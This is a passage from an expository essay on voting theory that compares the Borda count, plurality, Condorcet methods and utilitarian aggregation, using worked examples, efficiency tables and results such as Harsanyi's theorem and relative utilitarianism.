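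With three options, we can show why by constructing a counterexample for every other value of t. If t is above one half, A can win by coming second often. Let L voters rank B, A, C, another L rank C, A, B, and K rank B, C, A. The first 2L voters split evenly between A and each rival, so the last K make A the Condorcet loser. A scores 2tL, B scores L + K, and C scores slightly less than B or the same. A therefore wins if

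(2t − 1)L > K

For t = 0.6, six voters in each of the first two groups and one in the third are enough for A to win, with 7.2 points to B's 7 and C's 6.6.

If t is below one half, A can win by dividing opinion. Let L voters rank A first and L rank it last, with B and C sharing the other places evenly, and add K voters who rank B, C, A. A again loses both contests, but it scores L while B scores L/2 + tL + K. It wins if

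(1/2 − t)L > K

For t = 0.4, this takes 25 voters, with L = 12 and K = 1. The required number of voters grows without limit as t approaches one half, and neither construction works at exactly one half.

Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, prove that for any positional rule other than Borda and any second positional rule, there is a profile in which the first elects a Condorcet loser and the second does not. With the 13 voters above, t = 0.6 elects the Condorcet loser A, while plurality elects B, who has seven first places. A rule close to Borda, such as t = 0.499, may elect a Condorcet loser less often than plurality does, but it will still elect one in some elections where plurality does not.

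Among positional rules for three options, only plurality guarantees that a majority's favourite wins, and only the Borda count guarantees that a Condorcet loser doesn't, so a designer can't have both guarantees. Fox and Bruyns's doubling rule, with t = 1/3, provides neither.

### A winner near the bottom of most ballots

The Borda count's guarantee covers only options that most voters rank last, so an option that most voters rank second to last can still win. Suppose there are five options. Sixty per cent of voters rank A fourth and 40% rank it first, and the other four options appear equally often in each of the remaining places. Per 100 voters, A gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 4 = 220 points and each of the others gets 195. A wins, even though 60% of the voters prefer three of the four other options to it.

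The largest share that can rank a winner second to last follows from the requirement that a winner score at least the average, which is (m−1)/2 points per voter. If a share q of voters rank an option second to last, they give it one point each, and the rest can give it at most m−1. So

q + (1−q)(m−1) ≥ (m−1)/2

and therefore

q ≤ (m−1)/(2(m−2))

The limit is 75% with four options, 67% with five and 56% with ten, and it approaches 50% as the number of options grows. At the limit, all the options tie.

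An even larger share of voters can rank the winner in the lower half if they place it above last. The same calculation shows that the share ranking it kth from the bottom must be below (m−1)/(2(m−k)), as long as this is no more than 1. With ten options, for example, just under 90% of voters can rank the winner sixth (fifth from the bottom) if the rest rank it first.

Switching to majority rule doesn't solve this problem. In the five-option example, the 60% of voters who rank A second to last disagree about which option is worse. Each of the other four options is last for a quarter of them, or 15% of all voters. Together with the 40% who rank A first, they form a 55% majority that prefers A to that option. A therefore wins every head-to-head contest and is the Condorcet winner, even though most voters are unhappy with it. The limits just derived also apply to any Condorcet winner, because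 its average pairwise share is always above one half.

### How often does each rule elect the Condorcet winner?

These examples show what can happen but not how often. Voting theorists measure a rule's Condorcet efficiency, the probability that it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. This depends on how likely each profile is. *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?*, by Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker, describes the two most common assumptions. Under impartial culture, each voter independently picks a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Under impartial anonymous culture, every possible division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely.

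Under the impartial culture assumption, a large electorate divides almost evenly among the six rankings of three options, so every contest is nearly a tie. The impartial anonymous culture assumption also allows lopsided electorates.

Kamwa (2019), in *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect*, calculated how often the winner under each positional rule loses to one or both of the other options, for three options and a very large number of voters. His probabilities imply the following percentages, each for the elections that have a Condorcet winner (and therefore, with three options, also a Condorcet loser):

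| Rule | Elects Condorcet winner, impartial culture | Elects Condorcet winner, impartial anonymous culture | Elects Condorcet loser, impartial culture | Elects Condorcet loser, impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (t = 0) | 75.7% | 88.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| t = 0.2 | 83.0% | 91.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| t = 0.4 | 89.1% | 92.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Borda (t = 0.5) | 90.1% | 91.1% | 0% | 0% |
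| t = 0.8 | 83.0% | 75.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Anti-plurality (t = 1) | 75.7% | 63.0% | 3.7% | 3.1% |

The Borda count is the best positional rule for electing Condorcet winners under impartial culture, but not under impartial anonymous culture. Cervone and colleagues proved that the best value of t under the second assumption is about 0.37, correcting an earlier published claim that it was one half. The improvement is small. Their formula gives an efficiency of 92.5% at that value, against 91.1% for Borda. They also found that, under the same assumption, Borda is still the best rule for ordering a given pair of options as the majority does (it succeeds 91% of the time) and for reproducing the whole majority ranking when there is one (82%).

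Borda's advantage over plurality depends heavily on the assumption used. It is 14 percentage points under impartial culture and three under impartial anonymous culture. Neither assumption allows for parties, well-known candidates or shared opinions that make some rankings more common than others.

### Evidence from real elections

Observed plurality failures seem to be rarer than either model predicts. Kamwa cites a 1978 paper in which Colman and Pountney combined the results of the 1966 British general election with survey data on how voters ranked the parties. They found that in 15 of 261 three-way contests, or about 6%, a majority preferred one of the losers to the plurality winner. Kamwa's calculations give 31% under impartial culture and 17% under impartial anonymous culture. The British figure depends on the surveys because the ballots recorded only first choices.

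Fox and Bruyns used five variants of the Borda count to recount ballots from 421 ranked-choice elections held in the United States between 2004 and 2023. Majority failures were rare or absent, depending on the variant. The variant matters because many voters rank only a few candidates, and the variants differ in how they score incomplete ballots or how they space the points. The voting rule still affects who wins. Fox and Bruyns cite McCune and McCune (2024), who compared voting methods on American ranked-choice ballots and found that plurality and one version of the Borda count agreed on the winner only about 76% of the time.

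In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, the instant-runoff winner was not the Condorcet winner. Mary Peltola had 75,756 first choices, Sarah Palin 59,010 and Nick Begich 53,834. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin. But in the ballots that Fox and Bruyns reproduce, Begich is the Condorcet winner because he beats both rivals head to head, Peltola by 87,989 to 79,434 and Palin by 101,241 to 63,709.

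Begich also wins under a Borda count that divides the leftover points equally among the candidates a voter doesn't list, as the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, Begich gets about 211,600 points, Peltola 186,900 and Palin 167,300. More than 70% of the voters ranked someone else first, but few of those who ranked all three put Begich last. Voters filled in these ballots for an instant runoff, though, and might have ranked the candidates differently under the Borda count.

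### Broad support or a majority's favourite?

Someone who prefers Borda winners can point to the five voters at the start of this section. Every voter ranks B first or second, while two rank A last. Electing B instead of A moves three voters down one place, from first choice to second, and moves the other two up two places, from last choice to first. Majority rule would let the three decide regardless of how the other two felt, so if the same three agree on every issue, the other two may never get their way.

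In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan treat this concern as a conflict between respecting majorities and giving weight to strong minority preferences. They quote earlier work by Baharad and Nitzan, which distinguishes the tyranny of a permanent majority from the power of whatever majority forms on an issue. Baharad and Nitzan consider the second less menacing and perhaps acceptable, but it still leaves a large group of losers who may feel alienated.

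A majoritarian can reply that B's second places show only that three voters like B more than C, and those voters may strongly dislike both. If C withdrew, A would beat B by 3 to 2, so B wins only because the ballot includes C, which nobody ranks first. The result may also be unstable, since three of the five voters would support a motion to replace B with A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives stability as a main argument for Condorcet winners, which can defeat any challenger in a majority vote.

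Majoritarians also use the argument from compromise. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago recommends electing Condorcet winners partly because it considers a happy medium better than either of two opposing extremes. Begich was such a compromise in Alaska, and both the Condorcet approach and the Borda count would elect him. But the Borda count doesn't always favour a compromise. In the five-option example, it elects an option that 40% of the voters rank first and everyone else ranks fourth. A Borda winner has the best average place, which an option can achieve by being moderately popular with everyone or by being very popular with some voters and unpopular with the rest.

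Nitzan and Nitzan compare what each rule sacrifices when a majority prefers A and the Borda count prefers B. They define the loss from majority rule as B's lead in Borda points divided by B's total, and the loss from the Borda count as A's lead in votes over B divided by the number of voters who prefer A. In the five-voter example, the loss is (7 − 6)/7, or 14%, under majority rule and (3 − 2)/3, or 33%, under the Borda count. For Condorcet's 81 voters, it is 8/109, or 7%, under majority rule and 1/41, or 2%, under the Borda count. Nitzan and Nitzan find that the average loss over possible profiles and pairs of options is smaller under majority rule.

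Nitzan and Nitzan's conclusion depends on treating a percentage of Borda points as being as important as the same percentage of a majority's votes. They acknowledge that the two could be weighted differently. With the same method, they also find plurality better than majority rule, even though plurality can elect an option that most voters rank last. Anyone who considers that a decisive fault, as Borda and Condorcet did, has reason to doubt the method.

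## How does adding ranks differ from adding utilities?

The Borda count and the utilitarian sum both give each option one number per person and add up the numbers. The Borda count uses ranks and the utilitarian sum uses utilities, so they can order the options differently even when everyone votes sincerely.

### From utilities to ranks

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, express the difference in a single identity. Write u(x, z) for the utility of option x to person z. Then

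average utility(x) = the mean, over all people z, of u(x, z)

Now let F_z(v) be the share of options that person z values at less than v, where options worth exactly v count half. The identity is

normalised Borda(x) = the mean, over all people z, of F_z(u(x, z))

Suppose we compare x with each option in turn for one person z, giving x a score of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average of these scores is F_z(u(x, z)). Averaging each comparison over people gives the pairwise share of x against that option, and the mean of these shares is the normalised Borda score, which is therefore the average of F_z(u(x, z)) over people.

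Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare x with itself, which always gives a tie. If s is the score without this extra comparison, theirs is ((m−1)s + 1/2)/m for m options. This pulls every score towards one half but leaves the order unchanged.

Applying F_z removes each person's scale and the sizes of the gaps between utilities. If we leave out an option's comparison with itself, utilities of 10, 9 and 0 become 1, 1/2 and 0, and so do utilities of 1,000, 100 and 0.

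In exchange, the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a person whose utilities for three options are 10, 9 and 0 now has two more to rank, worth 9.7 and 9.5. The option worth 9 keeps that utility, but it now ranks above one of four others instead of one of two, so its value under F_z falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

If a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, F_z rises steeply in the middle and flattens out at both ends. For a standard normal distribution, an improvement from 0 to 1 adds 0.34 to an option's value under F_z, while an improvement from 2 to 3 adds only 0.02. So the Borda count gives less weight to very good and very bad outcomes than average utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this can be an advantage or a drawback, depending on the setting.

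### When Borda disagrees with both majorities and average utility

One might expect the Borda count to depart from average utility only when a majority does too. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed an example with three options that shows otherwise:

| People | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
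| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |

The average utilities are 0.6 × 10 = 6 for A, 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 for B, and 2 for C. Majorities agree with this order, since 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. The Borda scores, including each option's tie with itself, are

- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60
- C: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33

So B wins. Without the ties, the scores are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25.

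The two methods disagree because they weigh each group's gain or loss differently when A replaces B. In utilities, the 60% gain 7 units each, the 30% lose 3 and the 10% lose 1, for an average gain of 4.2 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 3.2. In ranks, the 60% move up one place, the 30% move down two and the 10% move down one, for a net change of 60 − 60 − 10 = −10 points per 100 people. Under the Borda count, a loss of 3 units counts twice as much as a gain of 7 because the 30% rank C between A and B, while the 60% do not.

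The Borda scores of A and B depend on where voters rank C, even when everyone's utilities for A and B stay the same. If C were worth −1 to everyone instead of 2, it would come last on every ballot, and A would beat B by 160 points to 140.

The same ballots could also have come from people for whom B has the highest average utility. Suppose the 60% value A at 4 instead of 10. They still rank A, B, C, but A's average utility is now 2.4, below B's 2.8. A has the highest average utility only if the 60% value it at more than about 4.67, and the ballots don't show whether they do.

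### A small loss to many and a large gain to a few

With only two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which this could do harm. A company offers an AI assistant that helps high-school students apply to college, and trains it on which answers users prefer. Such training can amount to ranking answers by Borda count, as a later section explains. The assistant could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else.

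The example has no utilities, so the ones below are invented. Suppose that 80% of users are high-income, that mentioning the grant costs each of them 1 unit, and that it gives each low-income student 20 units:

| Option | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | −1 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

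Average utility favours mentioning the grant whenever a low-income student gains more than four times what a high-income student loses. The Borda count favours leaving it out, whatever the size of the gain. Surveying a more representative group of students would change this only if at least half of them needed the grant.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

A better way of analysing the comparisons wouldn't solve the problem either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two options and two equally large groups. Everyone values A at 0, and there are two possibilities for B:

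| Case | Half value B at | The others value B at | Average utility of B | Share who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1/2 |

B has the higher average utility in case 1, and A does in case 2. But the comparisons look the same in both cases, so a method that uses only comparisons and doesn't decide by chance must give the same answer in both. If it puts B above A, it is wrong in case 2. If it puts A above B or declares a tie, it is wrong in case 1.

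Even full rankings of many options determine which of two options has the higher average utility only when nobody disagrees about which of the two is better. If at least one person prefers A to B, we can add a large number to that person's utility for A and for everything they rank above A. Their ranking stays the same, but A's average utility can now exceed B's by as much as we like. If someone else prefers B to A, we can do the same for B.

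To get further, we need either assumptions about how utilities vary, which the next section examines, or reports of the utilities themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such reports by least squares gives the average utility of each option.

### The case for adding utilities

All this counts against the Borda count only if average utility is the right standard and we can measure and add utilities.

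John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive numerical utilities from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone ranks A first, B second and C third. We offer them either B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and raise p until they are indifferent. If we set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0, the utility of B is this value of p. Two people with the same ranking can therefore have different utilities for B. It is 0.9 for someone who would exchange B only for at least a 90% chance of A, and 0.1 for someone who would accept a 10% chance. The method requires preferences over lotteries to meet the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, and the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary.

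In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used these utilities to argue that society should add them. His aggregation theorem makes three assumptions in the version that Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out:

- Everyone's preferences over lotteries satisfy expected utility theory, and so do society's.
- If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does society. If, in addition, someone prefers p, society prefers p (the strong Pareto principle).
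- For each person, there are two lotteries that matter only to that person, because everyone else is indifferent between them.

It follows that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights:

W(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

Here vᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and c is a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a proof whose central step is as follows. Suppose that for every person, the utility of D equals the utility of A plus that of B minus that of C. Then everyone is indifferent between an even chance of A or B and an even chance of C or D. By the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent too, so W(D) = W(A) + W(B) − W(C). W must therefore satisfy this equation whenever every person's utility does, and only weighted sums of individual utilities (plus a constant)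 always meet this requirement.

Adding ranks can favor a lottery over an option that every voter prefers. Suppose every voter values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and we judge lotteries by their expected Borda points. B for certain earns one point per voter. A lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C earns 1.2 points per voter, so it wins. But every voter prefers B, because B is worth 9 to them and the lottery is worth 6.

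Harsanyi also made an argument that uses a veil of ignorance. An observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society will want to maximise expected utility, which here is average utility. The argument assumes that all observers would have the same preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that critics have disputed this assumption a great deal.

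### Objections to adding utilities

Harsanyi's theorem shows that society should use a weighted sum but, as Peitler and Schlag point out, it doesn't identify the weights. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, nothing changes. Her choices between lotteries can show that she cares twice as much about one difference as about another, but not whether she cares more than Ben does. In the grant example, the numbers −1 and 20 already include a comparison between students that their choices between lotteries couldn't establish.

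Amartya Sen further objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is only one way of representing a person's preferences over lotteries and need not measure how well off the person is. Weymark later made this objection precise. Suppose utility and well-being are both measured on a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A. A cautious person may prefer B for certain to a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, even if B is only halfway between C and A in how good it is for her. Her utility for B is then above 0.6, although her well-being from B is 0.5. In *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, Maskin (2022) similarly distinguishes attitudes to risk from strength of preference, and doubts that attitudes to risk matter morally in an election, whose outcome is a candidate and not a lottery. Karni and Weymark accept that only a moral judgement can make these utilities the right ones to add, and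 they make that judgement.

People can also exaggerate their utilities. In the grant example, suppose the high-income students report a loss of 10 units instead of 1. The reported average for mentioning the grant falls from 3.2 to −4, so the grant is not mentioned. If reports must lie between −20 and 20, everyone has a reason to report an extreme value, and if everyone does so, the sum gives the same result as a majority vote. Maskin considers this a greater weakness than the Borda count's exposure to insincere voting, because it arises even with two options. In a majority vote between two options, nobody can gain by misreporting their preference.

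Even if all reports are honest, a few people may dominate a sum of utilities. In a group of 1,000, one person who gains 1,000 units outweighs the other 999 if they lose 1 unit each. Under the Borda count with m options, one voter can add at most m−1 points to an option's lead over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But the low-income students in their example are also a minority with strong preferences. The students and fanatics may report equally large utilities, so helping the students without giving way to fanatics requires looking at what the preferences are about.

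### Rescaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism limits each person's influence but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps. It sets each person's best option to 1 and their worst to 0, places everything else in proportion, and then adds. For the three-option example this gives:

| People | Rescaled utilities of A, B, C | Share of other options ranked lower, for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
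| 60% | 1, 0.125, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 30% | 0, 1, 0.67 | 0, 1, 0.5 |
| 10% | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Average | 0.60, 0.425, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.25 |

With three options, this differs from the Borda count only in how it scores the middle option. The 60% think B is barely better than C, so each gives B 0.125 instead of 0.5. A then wins, as it does on average utility.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that only this rule satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They open with Arrow's remark that meaningful comparisons of how strongly two people feel have to draw on other alternatives, and so violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their main change is to drop the requirement that social preferences ignore differences in intensity.

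Karni and Weymark derive the rule by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose Ann prefers lottery p to lottery q, Ben prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent. If both preferences have the same strength d on the 0-to-1 scale, the new condition requires society to be indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility for p exceeds its utility for q by d times Ann's weight minus d times Ben's. This difference is zero only if the two weights are equal. The same holds for every pair of people, so all the weights are equal.

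Rescaling discards the overall size of each person's stake. The 2026 paper *Rational Bargaining* describes two people bargaining over an item that one values at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the person who values it at $100, but a rule that ignores scale must treat them as if both valued it at $50. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their approach treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. They follow Robbins, who held in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethical principle, not scientific demonstration.

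The result also depends on which options set the ends of the scale. If the only options are to mention the grant or leave it out, every student assigns 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and the high-income majority wins again. Peitler and Schlag discuss a starker example by Pearce. Under X, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under Y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. If each child's utilities are scaled to these two options alone, X wins by 4 to 1.

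Peitler and Schlag then add four outcomes that are conceivable but not available. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Each child's scale now runs from dying to having 1,001 toys. If 1,000 toys rate 0.999 on this scale, and the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys under Y, the total is 4 for X and 4.995 for Y.

The Borda count can't make this correction, even with all six outcomes on the ballot. Every child ranks Y, the only outcome in which nobody dies, above their own death and below the other four outcomes. Y therefore gets one point from each child, or five in all, while the other outcomes get 14 each, counting ties as half a point. Y also loses every head-to-head contest by 4 to 1, which makes it a Condorcet loser, and the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser.

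Peitler and Schlag show that choosing a scale corresponds to choosing which of two of Arrow's restrictions to keep. The first is Arrow's independence condition, which, as they read it, excludes information about options that aren't available. The second, which Arrow left implicit, is that removing an available option must not change how society ranks the rest. Keeping the first and relaxing the second leads to a scale based on the available options, while doing the opposite leads to a scale based on all possible options. Their theorems also assume expected utility theory, the strong Pareto principle, anonymity and enough possible options. Under either rule, adding an option that falls within everyone's existing range doesn't change how the other options are ranked, whereas under Borda it can.

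A scale based on all possible options requires someone to decide what is possible. If we add an outcome that is terrible for Ann alone, it becomes the bottom of her scale, and the differences between her other options shrink. She then has less influence over every choice that doesn't involve that outcome.

### Does the Borda count register intensity?

Maskin takes an option ranked between A and B as evidence that a voter's preference between them is stronger. He describes a setting in which this inference holds exactly. An observer doesn't know the voter's utilities but knows that each is an independent random draw from the same distribution. The expected difference in utility between A and B is then greater if the voter ranks a third option, C, between them than if not. For three draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, for example, the expected utilities are 3/4 for the best option,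 1/2 for the next and 1/4 for the worst. The expected difference is 1/2 across two places and 1/4 across one, the same two-to-one ratio as in the Borda count. With other distributions, the expected differences between adjacent places can be unequal.

This is an inference about averages, and it can fail when options are similar. In the three-option example, everyone's utilities for B and C are within one unit of each other, so C's utility is not independent of B's. The 30% rank C between B and A, which suggests a strong preference between B and A, but their utilities for the two differ by only 3 units. The difference is 7 units for the 60% who rank A and B next to each other.

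The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another, because its scores can stay the same when someone's preference grows stronger. If the 60% came to value A at 1,000 instead of 10, their ballots wouldn't change, so neither would the Borda scores. The scores do change if C becomes worse for everyone, although this has no effect on how strongly anyone prefers A to B.

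An ordinary ranking contains some information about the strength of preferences. As Karni and Weymark note, if someone ranks four options A, B, C, D, their preference for A over D must be stronger than their preference for B over C, because the smaller gap lies inside the larger one. We can't tell from the ranking whether A is further from B than C is from D, or how either gap compares with another person's. The Borda count supplies this missing information by treating every step as equal, both within each ballot and between ballots. Karni and Weymark describe their own measure of strength as the continuous analogue of this assumption.

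Nitzan and Nitzan treat a lead in Borda points as a sign of a minority's stronger preference, but they concede that the implied utilities are arbitrary, depend only on rank and are the same for everyone. In one of their examples, three voters rank the options Y, Z, W, X; X, Y, Z, W; and Z, Y, W, X. Two voters rank W one place above X, and the other ranks X three places above W, so X beats W by 3 points to 2. They count this as a case where the minority's preference is more intense. That may well be so, but the ballots would be the same if the voter who ranks X first were nearly indifferent among all four options and the other two detested X.

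Adding options can help a minority with a strong preference if the minority ranks them between the two options at issue. Suppose the high-income students in the grant example rank the answer that leaves out the grant just above the one that mentions it, while the low-income students rank the mention k places higher. Mentioning the grant then scores more Borda points if 0.2k is greater than 0.8, or k is greater than 4, so the low-income students must place at least four other answers between the two. Whether they do depends on both which answers the company includes and how much the students need the money.

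Maskin sees no better evidence of preference intensity than rankings, though he doesn't claim that one can always infer intensity from them. When there are only two options, rankings provide no such evidence, because every voter ranks one option exactly one place above the other.

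## How well do ranks stand in for utilities?

A ranking doesn't show how far apart a voter's utilities are, but we can estimate the gaps if we have some idea of how utilities vary. If utilities are random and evenly spread, no rule that uses only rankings gives a higher expected average utility than the Borda count. But the Borda count does very badly if we judge it by the worst case among all the utilities that fit the ballots, because its winner may be almost worthless to everyone.

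### Points as expected utilities

Suppose that each voter's utility for each option is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that we see only the resulting rankings. Let e₁ be the expected value of the highest of m draws, e₂ that of the second highest, and so on down to eₘ. A voter who ranks option x in place k then has an expected utility of eₖ for x. Other voters' ballots don't change this estimate, because their utilities are independent of hers. Adding over all voters gives

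expected total utility(x) = e₁ × (number ranking x first) + e₂ × (number ranking x second) + … + eₘ × (number ranking x last)

If the points for each place equal the expected utility of the option ranked there, electing the option with the highest score gives the highest expected average utility that any rule using only the rankings can achieve. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) proved this in *On the Justice of Decision Rules* for utilities that are drawn independently. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, proved it under a weaker condition, which allows one voter's utilities for different options to be correlated as long as the distribution treats all the options alike. They showed that the best rule meets Young's conditions of anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity, so it must give points for places.

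In Maskin's example of three uniform draws, the expected utilities are equally spaced. To see why this holds for any number of options, place m + 1 points at random on a circle. They divide it into m + 1 arcs, and by symmetry every arc has the same expected length. Now cut the circle at one of the points and straighten it into a line from 0 to 1. The other m points are m independent uniform draws, and the expected gap between neighbours is 1/(m + 1). So

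eₖ = (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1)

Each place is worth 1/(m + 1) more than the next, which makes the Borda count the best rule. Weber (1978) had already found, in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, that with uniform utilities the Borda count is the best positional rule as the electorate grows without limit. Boutilier and colleagues' result holds for any number of voters and covers all rules that use rankings.

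### When unequal steps are better

Under an exponential distribution, most options are worth little to a voter and a few are worth a lot. Take one with a mean of 1. The lowest of j independent draws then has an expected value of 1/j, so the lowest of three is worth 1/3 on average. The distribution also has no memory: if we know that a draw exceeds some level, the expected excess is still 1. The two higher draws therefore start afresh from the lowest one. The lower of the two exceeds it by 1/2 on average, and the highest exceeds that by another 1:

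- third place: 1/3
- second place: 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6
- first place: 5/6 + 1 = 11/6

The step from second to first is twice the step from third to second, so second place is worth t = (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3, as in Fox and Bruyns's doubling rule.

This can change the result. In the 15-voter profile from the first section, uniform utilities give C an expected total of 8, against 7.75 for B and 6.75 for A. With exponential utilities, B and C tie at 15.5 and A gets 14. With more options, the exponential case favours the top of the ballot more, because the step between places k and k + 1 is worth 1/k. With ten options, the step from second to first is worth nine times the step from tenth to ninth.

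Apesteguia and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of utilities falls as utility rises, the best gaps in points between neighbouring ranks grow towards the top of the ballot, as under plurality. If the density rises, the best gaps are larger at the bottom, as under anti-plurality. Where many utilities lie close together, neighbouring options differ little in utility, so their points should differ little too.

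A bell curve has most of its values in the middle, so the middle steps are smaller. For four options and a standard normal distribution, the steps are about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73. If voters love or hate each option, with utilities of 1 or 0 equally likely, the steps are 1/4, 3/8 and 1/4. With three options, any symmetric distribution gives equal steps, because the expected middle value is halfway between the expected highest and lowest values. The Borda count is therefore the best rule for three options under a normal distribution as well as a uniform one.

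The best points also depend on what we want to maximise. Apesteguia and colleagues considered judging an option by the utility of the person it leaves worst off, or of the person it leaves best off. They derived approximate scoring vectors by replacing the distribution of utility at each place with an exponential distribution with the same mean. For three options and uniform utilities, their formulas give t = 3/4 for the worst-off criterion and t = 1/4 for the best-off one. Someone who wants to protect the worst off therefore has a reason to give second place more credit than the Borda count does.

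### How much of the possible gain does each rule achieve?

Being the best rule for rankings doesn't guarantee a good result, since rankings leave so much out. Voting theorists measure a rule's social utility efficiency, which Weber called effectiveness:

efficiency = (expected utility of the winner − expected utility of a random option) / (expected utility of the best option − expected utility of a random option)

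A rule that always elects the option with the highest average utility scores 100%, and drawing an option by lot scores 0. endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, transcribed Weber's formulas for uniform utilities and very large electorates. They are √(m/(m + 1)) for the Borda count and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality:

| Number of options | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
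| 3 | 75.0% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 95.3% |
| Limit as options increase | 0% | 100% |

With two options, the Borda count and voting for one favourite are both majority votes, which lose almost a fifth of the possible gain. As options are added, a full ranking gives a better estimate of each voter's utilities, while a vote for one favourite leaves out more of the voter's preferences.

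The efficiency in a large electorate equals the correlation between the points a ballot gives the options and the voter's utilities for them, measured from that voter's own average. We can use this to work out what happens if a designer is wrong about the distribution. For three options:

| Rule | Uniform utilities | Exponential utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (t = 0) | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| t = 1/3 | 85.0% | 76.4% |
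| Borda (t = 1/2) | 86.6% | 75.0% |
| Anti-plurality (t = 1) | 75.0% | 57.7% |

When utilities are exponential, the Borda count does only 1.4 percentage points worse than the best rule. Its equal steps are a fairly safe choice here even if the argument for them fails. Anti-plurality is much riskier because it ignores the difference between first and second place, which is the largest in the exponential case.

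A little information about intensity can be as useful as a full ranking. In approval voting, voters may vote for as many options as they like. If each voter approves every option she values above her own average, approval voting has an efficiency of 87.5% with three options and uniform utilities, compared with 86.6% for the Borda count. An approval ballot doesn't separate a voter's first and second choices when she approves both, but it shows whether she values her middle option closer to her best or her worst.

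These percentages are shares of a gain that may be small. According to endolith's transcription, with 25 voters and three options the expected total utility is 13.56 for the Borda winner and 13.43 for the plurality winner. A random option has an expected total of 12.5, and Weber's formula for the best option gives about 13.7.

Boutilier and colleagues simulated elections with uniform utilities, drawing 1,000 profiles for each of four combinations of 50 or 100 voters and 3, 10 or 20 options. For each profile, they divided the best option's total utility by the Borda winner's. The average ratio was between 1.003 and 1.007, and no profile had a ratio above 1.1. With ten options and 100 voters, the average was 1.0036. But a random option would also have done fairly well in that case, since its expected total is 50 and the best option's is about 54.4, a ratio of 1.09.

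Earlier simulations used more varied assumptions. Merrill's *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984) compared systems by how often they elect a Condorcet winner and by their social utility efficiency. It used both random societies and spatial models, in which voters and candidates have positions. Apesteguia and colleagues report that simulations by Merrill and Bordley (1983) show that other rules can do better than plurality in utilitarian terms.

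### When some options are better than others

The results for random utilities assume that no option is better than another in advance. In many real choices, some options are better on average, and people differ around that average. Write the utility of option x to person z as

u(x, z) = average utility(x) + deviation(x, z)

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count and average utility rank the options in the same order if the deviations for different options are independent and identically distributed. They also assumed that two options' deviations can come arbitrarily close, which rules out some unusual distributions.

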